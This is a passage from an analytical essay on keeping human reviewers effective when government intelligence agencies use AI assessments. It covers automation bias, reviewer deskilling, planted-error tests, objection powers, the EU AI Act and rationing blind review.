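The AI in this experiment was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons, and the researchers say their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. They also measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Still, in both this experiment and the 10 datasets, people had useful information of their own but combined it poorly with the AI's.

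*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, distinguishes two standards of success. "Augmentation" means that a human with AI does better than the human alone, and "synergy" means that the combination does better than either alone. The review did not find synergy on average. In the worked example, advice achieves augmentation but not synergy, because 75.4% is higher than the analyst's 70% but lower than the AI's 80%. The review covers experiments from before 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since. This may well have made synergy harder to reach, because the human now has to add something to a stronger system.

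*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, 2023) summarises a mathematical model in which an AI reduces a long list to a few options and a human picks one. If the human is completely anchored on the AI's ranking, the pair can never outperform the better of the two working alone, however skilled the human is. If their rankings are independent and equally accurate, showing the human the AI's top two options is enough for the pair to outperform either one alone. This is harder to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the human.

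### When the AI is the better forecaster

For some questions that governments care about, AI systems have probably caught up with the best humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times).

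The best human forecasters have not clearly fallen behind AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of 10 professional forecasters with a team of the 10 best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But most government analysts are not professional forecasters, so an agency should expect many of its reviewers to be less accurate than the AI on such questions.

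Tournament questions have clear answers that usually arrive within months. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, it is an open question whether AI systems would do as well on vaguer questions about the distant future. Conditional questions, such as how a treaty member would react if inspectors arrived, are also harder for them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts it interviewed thought AI still trailed the best humans on them, but had no current measurements. A minister deciding whether to demand an inspection needs answers to both tournament-style and conditional questions, and an AI's record on one kind is limited evidence of how well it would do on the other.

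When the AI is more accurate than the human analysts, letting them outvote it is a mistake. The figures in the table are for analysts who are right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Tie-break accuracy | Questions with a disagreement | Disagreements in which the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.6% | 38% | 37% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 34% | 21% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 32% | 11% |

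When the AI is 90% or 95% accurate, the government would get more right answers by following it than by using the tie-break rule. But the first analyst still disagrees with 70% of the AI's errors in every row, so a less accurate analyst can help catch errors even when counting their vote no longer improves the answer. Finding each error takes more work as the AI improves, and at 95% a service would have to investigate about nine disagreements to find one. That much checking would be reasonable before boarding a ship but wasteful for a routine report on grain prices.

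The 70% is also optimistic, because a better AI's remaining errors may be mostly on questions that are hard for the analyst too.

Human judgments are also worth keeping, even if they are worse on average, because they can reveal systematic AI errors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that replacing human forecasts with AI forecasts exchanges idiosyncratic errors for systematic ones. Ten analysts who misjudge ten treaty sites will probably err in different directions and for different reasons. One AI system that misreads cooling equipment may make the same mistake at all ten sites, and the government could accuse several countries because of a single error. An analyst who repeatedly disagrees with the AI about cooling equipment could reveal the pattern, even if they are wrong about many of the sites.

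### Information that only the human has

A less accurate analyst can also help by using information the AI doesn't have. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI used only the X-ray. Giving radiologists the clinical history as well, including notes from the treating doctor and laboratory results, reduced their average error by a modest 4%.

The separate estimates also contained more information together than either did alone. Agarwal and colleagues scored how well estimates distinguished patients with a condition from those without it, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The AI scored 0.85 alone and 0.88 when a statistical formula combined its estimates with those of radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's output. The researchers could fit that formula because they had an agreed answer for every patient, but a government would have such answers only for settled questions.

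An analyst who is less accurate than the AI overall can still raise accuracy without a vote. Suppose that 10 of every 100 questions depend on a source that the AI isn't allowed to read, such as a foreign official's confidential remarks. On those 10, the AI is right 5 times and the analyst 9 times. On the other 90, the AI is right 81 times and the analyst 63. In total, the AI gets 86 right and the analyst 72. But a government that follows the analyst on the 10 questions and the AI on the rest gets 90 right.

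This works only if someone can identify the 10 questions in advance. "I know this region" is too vague, because any analyst who disagreed with the AI could claim it. The analyst should have to name the source and explain how it bears on the answer. Where the rules allow it, giving the source to the AI may be simpler. Agarwal and colleagues' AI lacked the clinical histories partly because privacy law makes them hard to collect for training, but a current language model could read them if given access.

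Analysts can add this kind of knowledge in the second, dated answer that the blind procedure already allows. If analyst A moves from 30% to 15% because a trusted contact toured the site and saw empty server halls, the coordinator knows that the change comes from evidence the AI never had. The minister has a specific reason to give A's estimate more weight on this question, even if the AI has a better overall record.

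## Keeping reviewers able to disagree

An analyst who catches 70% of an AI's errors in the first month of a new review procedure may catch far fewer a year later. By then, the analyst will have read many sound assessments and seldom found an error by checking carefully, and every objection will have taken time and perhaps annoyed somebody. Most experiments on AI advice last a single session, so there is little evidence about months of use. The best evidence comes from studies of colonoscopy.

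### Less attention for a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) uses a mathematical model to explain why reviewers might stop checking a good AI system. A simplified version shows how a better AI can lead to worse decisions even when the reviewer responds sensibly to it. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and a wrong one 0, and that checking always finds the right answer but takes 0.2 off that value. A reviewer who checks gets 0.8. Following an AI that is right 75% of the time yields 0.75 on average, so the reviewer checks everything and every decision is right. Following an AI that is right 85% of the time yields 0.85, so the reviewer stops checking and 15% of the decisions are wrong.

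To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because the applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their skills. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI and knew roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application when their AI was right 75% of the time, about 19 seconds when it was right 85% of the time, and about 20 seconds when they had no AI.

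The effect on their decisions is much less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with the weaker AI did better on a measure that also included confidence, but only at the edge of statistical significance. Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so overriding some of its recommendations made their results worse on balance.

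The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people spend less time on each case when they believe the AI is more accurate, but it doesn't justify buying a worse AI. The extra effort also shrank quickly, even though the whole job took only about an hour. In the first half of the main task, recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 12 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, and in the second half about 8 seconds longer. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests designing systems that prompt people to engage with a case before they see a recommendation, which a blind analysis already does.

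### Choosing and rewarding reviewers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and included the kinds of error that language models make on this task. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

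This result doesn't establish that a government should recruit sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards each participant's score were wrong, and being quick to object raises scores when errors are that common. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while a trusting one catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. With four errors in seven figures, the sceptic is right 73% of the time and the trusting reviewer 69%. But with 5 errors in 100 figures, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the trusting reviewer 79%.

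The sceptic still catches more errors, which may justify the false alarms before a military operation but probably not in a routine report. Beck and colleagues recommend using people with varied attitudes. That seems safer than selecting for one attitude, especially as their study can't show that scepticism itself caused the better results.

Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, but the offer had no consistent effect. The bonus was small, and people may already have been trying hard. Trying harder also doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which two digits were confused, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. An agency would probably gain more by assigning reviewers who know the subject than by paying bonuses to those who don't.

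The work an objection creates also matters. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one made slightly fewer rejections than those who only had to mark it as wrong. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, an agency that wants to hear objections shouldn't require a long form for each one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections.

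### Unaided skill after months with AI

Blind analysts have to be good at their work without AI, and they may lose some of that skill if they use AI for the rest of their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

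Something other than AI may have caused it. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes.

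A newer study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors performed the colonoscopies. The results don't rule out a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors, but any loss was probably smaller than the decline in Poland. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that learning with AI improved trainees'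 later work, although they studied only six doctors.

The Polish study is also relevant to whether rotating analysts through work without AI would preserve their skills. The AI was on or off depending on the date, and in the second period the doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If AI caused the decline, doing almost half of their work unaided did not prevent it.

Rotation is still worth trying, partly because it would show whether analysts are losing skill. An agency could have each analyst handle one file in five without AI and compare the results with the analyst's earlier unaided work. Lower accuracy on questions that have since been settled would be a warning, as would fewer alternative explanations. One in five is a guess, because none of these studies shows how much practice is enough. Finding polyps on a screen is also very different from judging why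 a government would hide chips, and the two skills may fade at different rates.

### Why people miss rare errors

Airport security staff have a similar problem, because very few of the bags they search contain a weapon. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for particular objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

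People stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. They also want stronger evidence before they report a problem, which can be rational. Suppose 60% of faulty assessments and 6% of sound ones contain an odd-looking figure. If half of all assessments are faulty, an odd figure means a 91% chance that something is wrong. If only 1 in 100 is faulty, the same figure means a 9% chance, and a busy reviewer may well let it pass. The remaining errors of a more accurate AI can therefore be harder to catch, even if they look exactly like the old ones.

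Many airports respond by making threats seem more common. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the weapon was not real. The pictures keep screeners in practice and give managers a record of how many the screeners catch.

### Planting errors in AI assessments

An agency could test its reviewers with planted errors in the same way. The coordinator would keep a log of mistakes the AI has made, then copy one into a sound assessment. In the treaty case, the altered copy might double one month's electricity reading, cite a customs record that doesn't exist, or leave out evidence about the factory next door. The coordinator would then have to adjust the rest of the text to fit, perhaps using the same AI system so that the style doesn't reveal the change. A second specialist should confirm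 that the error affects the conclusion and that a reviewer could find it. The errors also need to vary in difficulty. Beck and colleagues' participants were much better at spotting wrong digits than misapplied rules, so a test made up of typing errors would make a review look far better than it is.

The agency has to weigh the practice reviewers get from planted errors against the time it takes to review them. Suppose ten reviewers handle 400 AI assessments a year, of which 8 contain a serious error. Adding 40 altered copies would raise the share with errors from 2% to about 11%. Each reviewer would then see about five errors a year instead of fewer than one, and reviewing would take a tenth more time. The coordinator should spread the altered copies over the whole year. If they all arrive in one announced test week, reviewers will be unusually alert, and the result will overstate how many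 errors they normally catch.

The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches a decision-maker. The false report on the Chinese ship spread in a format that people trusted, and an altered assessment could do the same. Several precautions would reduce the risk:

- Two people outside the review team keep a register of altered copies, and the release system blocks every document on it.
- The reviewer learns about the planted error immediately after submitting the review.
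- The coordinator removes the altered copy from all searchable archives, so that no analyst or AI system later finds it and treats it as evidence.
- The coordinator stops planting errors during a crisis, when people may pass on a conclusion by phone before the review is finished.

The results are easy to overinterpret. A reviewer who catches 4 of 5 planted errors scores 80%, but a reviewer who on average catches only half of errors would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The table shows how slowly this uncertainty shrinks as the number of planted errors grows. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the score.

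| Planted errors caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to over 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

A reviewer who gets four planted errors a year would need more than 12 years to complete 50 tests. Ten reviewers together would complete 40 in one year, so the agency can learn roughly how well its review works as a whole, but it shouldn't base promotions on individual scores. The coordinator also has to count false alarms on sound assessments. Even a high score covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

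### Deadlines, careers and the power to halt

Reviewers who can find an error may not have time to look for it. Edmondson (2026), a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable results gradually make it harder for analysts to reach a deeper understanding or withhold judgment. He adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. If he is right, an agency that waits for mistakes before reducing the workload will act too late.

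A simple calculation can give earlier warning. If an assessment makes twelve factual claims and each takes 20 minutes to verify, a full check takes four hours, and a reviewer can complete two a day. If AI doubles the number of assessments and the agency hires no more reviewers, they must leave half of the claims unchecked or let a queue build up. Managers may prefer to leave claims unchecked because nobody notices. A fixed limit on assessments per reviewer would produce a queue instead, and managers would have to decide which assessments can wait.

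Disagreeing with the AI can also damage an analyst's career. An analyst who objects and turns out to be wrong has delayed a decision for nothing, while one who goes along with a wrong AI can point out that everybody else did too. Ordinary performance measures may make this worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the AI is wrong in only 140 of its 380 disagreements with the analyst. A manager who counts how often the analyst's objections prove correct would see a rate of 37%, even though those objections exposed 70% of the AI's errors. It would be fairer to judge an objection by its reasons and by whether it was worth checking given the evidence available at the time.

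An objection also has to have some effect. For example, a reviewer's written objection could pause the release of an assessment for a fixed period, such as 24 hours. Only a named official outside the team that produced the assessment could end the pause early, and they would have to record why. The time limit would prevent a single reviewer from blocking a decision indefinitely. A commander facing an immediate attack still needs the power to act without waiting, but should receive the objection along with the assessment.

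### Agency standards and the EU AI Act

The CIA's plan for AI "co-workers" makes these problems more pressing, because an analyst who works alongside an AI system all day has few chances to form a view before seeing its output.

Existing US standards only partly address this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that such standards are compatible with the fast pace of military operations. But the standards mostly describe the qualities of a good finished product, and a fluent AI draft can include a list of alternatives and a statement of confidence without anyone having thought about either. The directive also requires analysis to be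 independent of political considerations, but an analyst could meet that requirement with an argument taken entirely from an AI system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. The powers to disregard and stop the system are useful, but awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

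Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the closest the article comes to requiring independent review, but it does not require a blind second opinion, because both people are confirming an answer the system has already given.

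Most strategic intelligence work falls outside the Act, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An intelligence agency could still voluntarily adopt the requirement for two separate verifications, and improve on it by having one of the two people work blind.

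### Rationing blind review

No agency can afford two blind analysts for every question, so it needs a rule for deciding which questions get them. A rough estimate of the benefit is

benefit of blind review = chance the AI is wrong × chance the review exposes the error × harm avoided

Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of questions of a certain kind, and a blind review would expose half of those errors in time. The review then prevents a mistake in 10% of cases, so it is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake is more than ten times the cost of the review. This would easily justify a review before boarding a Chinese ship, but not before ordering a satellite photograph, where a mistake wastes only some satellite time. A review is also less valuable when the agency can undo the decision, because it can then avoid much of the harm without one.

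The estimates will be crude, and people may argue over them while the deadline approaches. A table agreed in advance is quicker to use.

| Decision | Time available | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and hard to reverse, such as a public accusation | Two weeks or more | Two blind analysts |
| Serious and hard to reverse | Hours or a few days | One blind analyst with the most important original documents |
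| Serious but reversible, such as new export checks | A week or more | One blind analyst |
| Minor or easily reversed | Any | Ordinary check, plus one blind analyst on a random sample |

Suppose a service produces 100 assessments a year and has 300 analyst-days for blind review, and each blind analyst needs five days per assessment. The service assigns two blind analysts to each of the 12 assessments that could lead to serious and irreversible action, which takes 120 days. It assigns one to each of the 20 that could lead to serious but reversible action, which takes 100 days, and one to each of 8 chosen at random from the other 68, which takes 40 days. That leaves 40 days for urgent cases, which nobody can schedule in advance.

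Officials who dislike the delay will be tempted to call a decision reversible or a deadline fixed. Somebody outside the office that wants the decision should therefore judge both points and ask what would happen if the decision came two days later. In many cases, little would change. If the deadline is real and the action can't be undone, the government can often take a smaller step first, such as following a ship instead of boarding it, while the blind analyst works.
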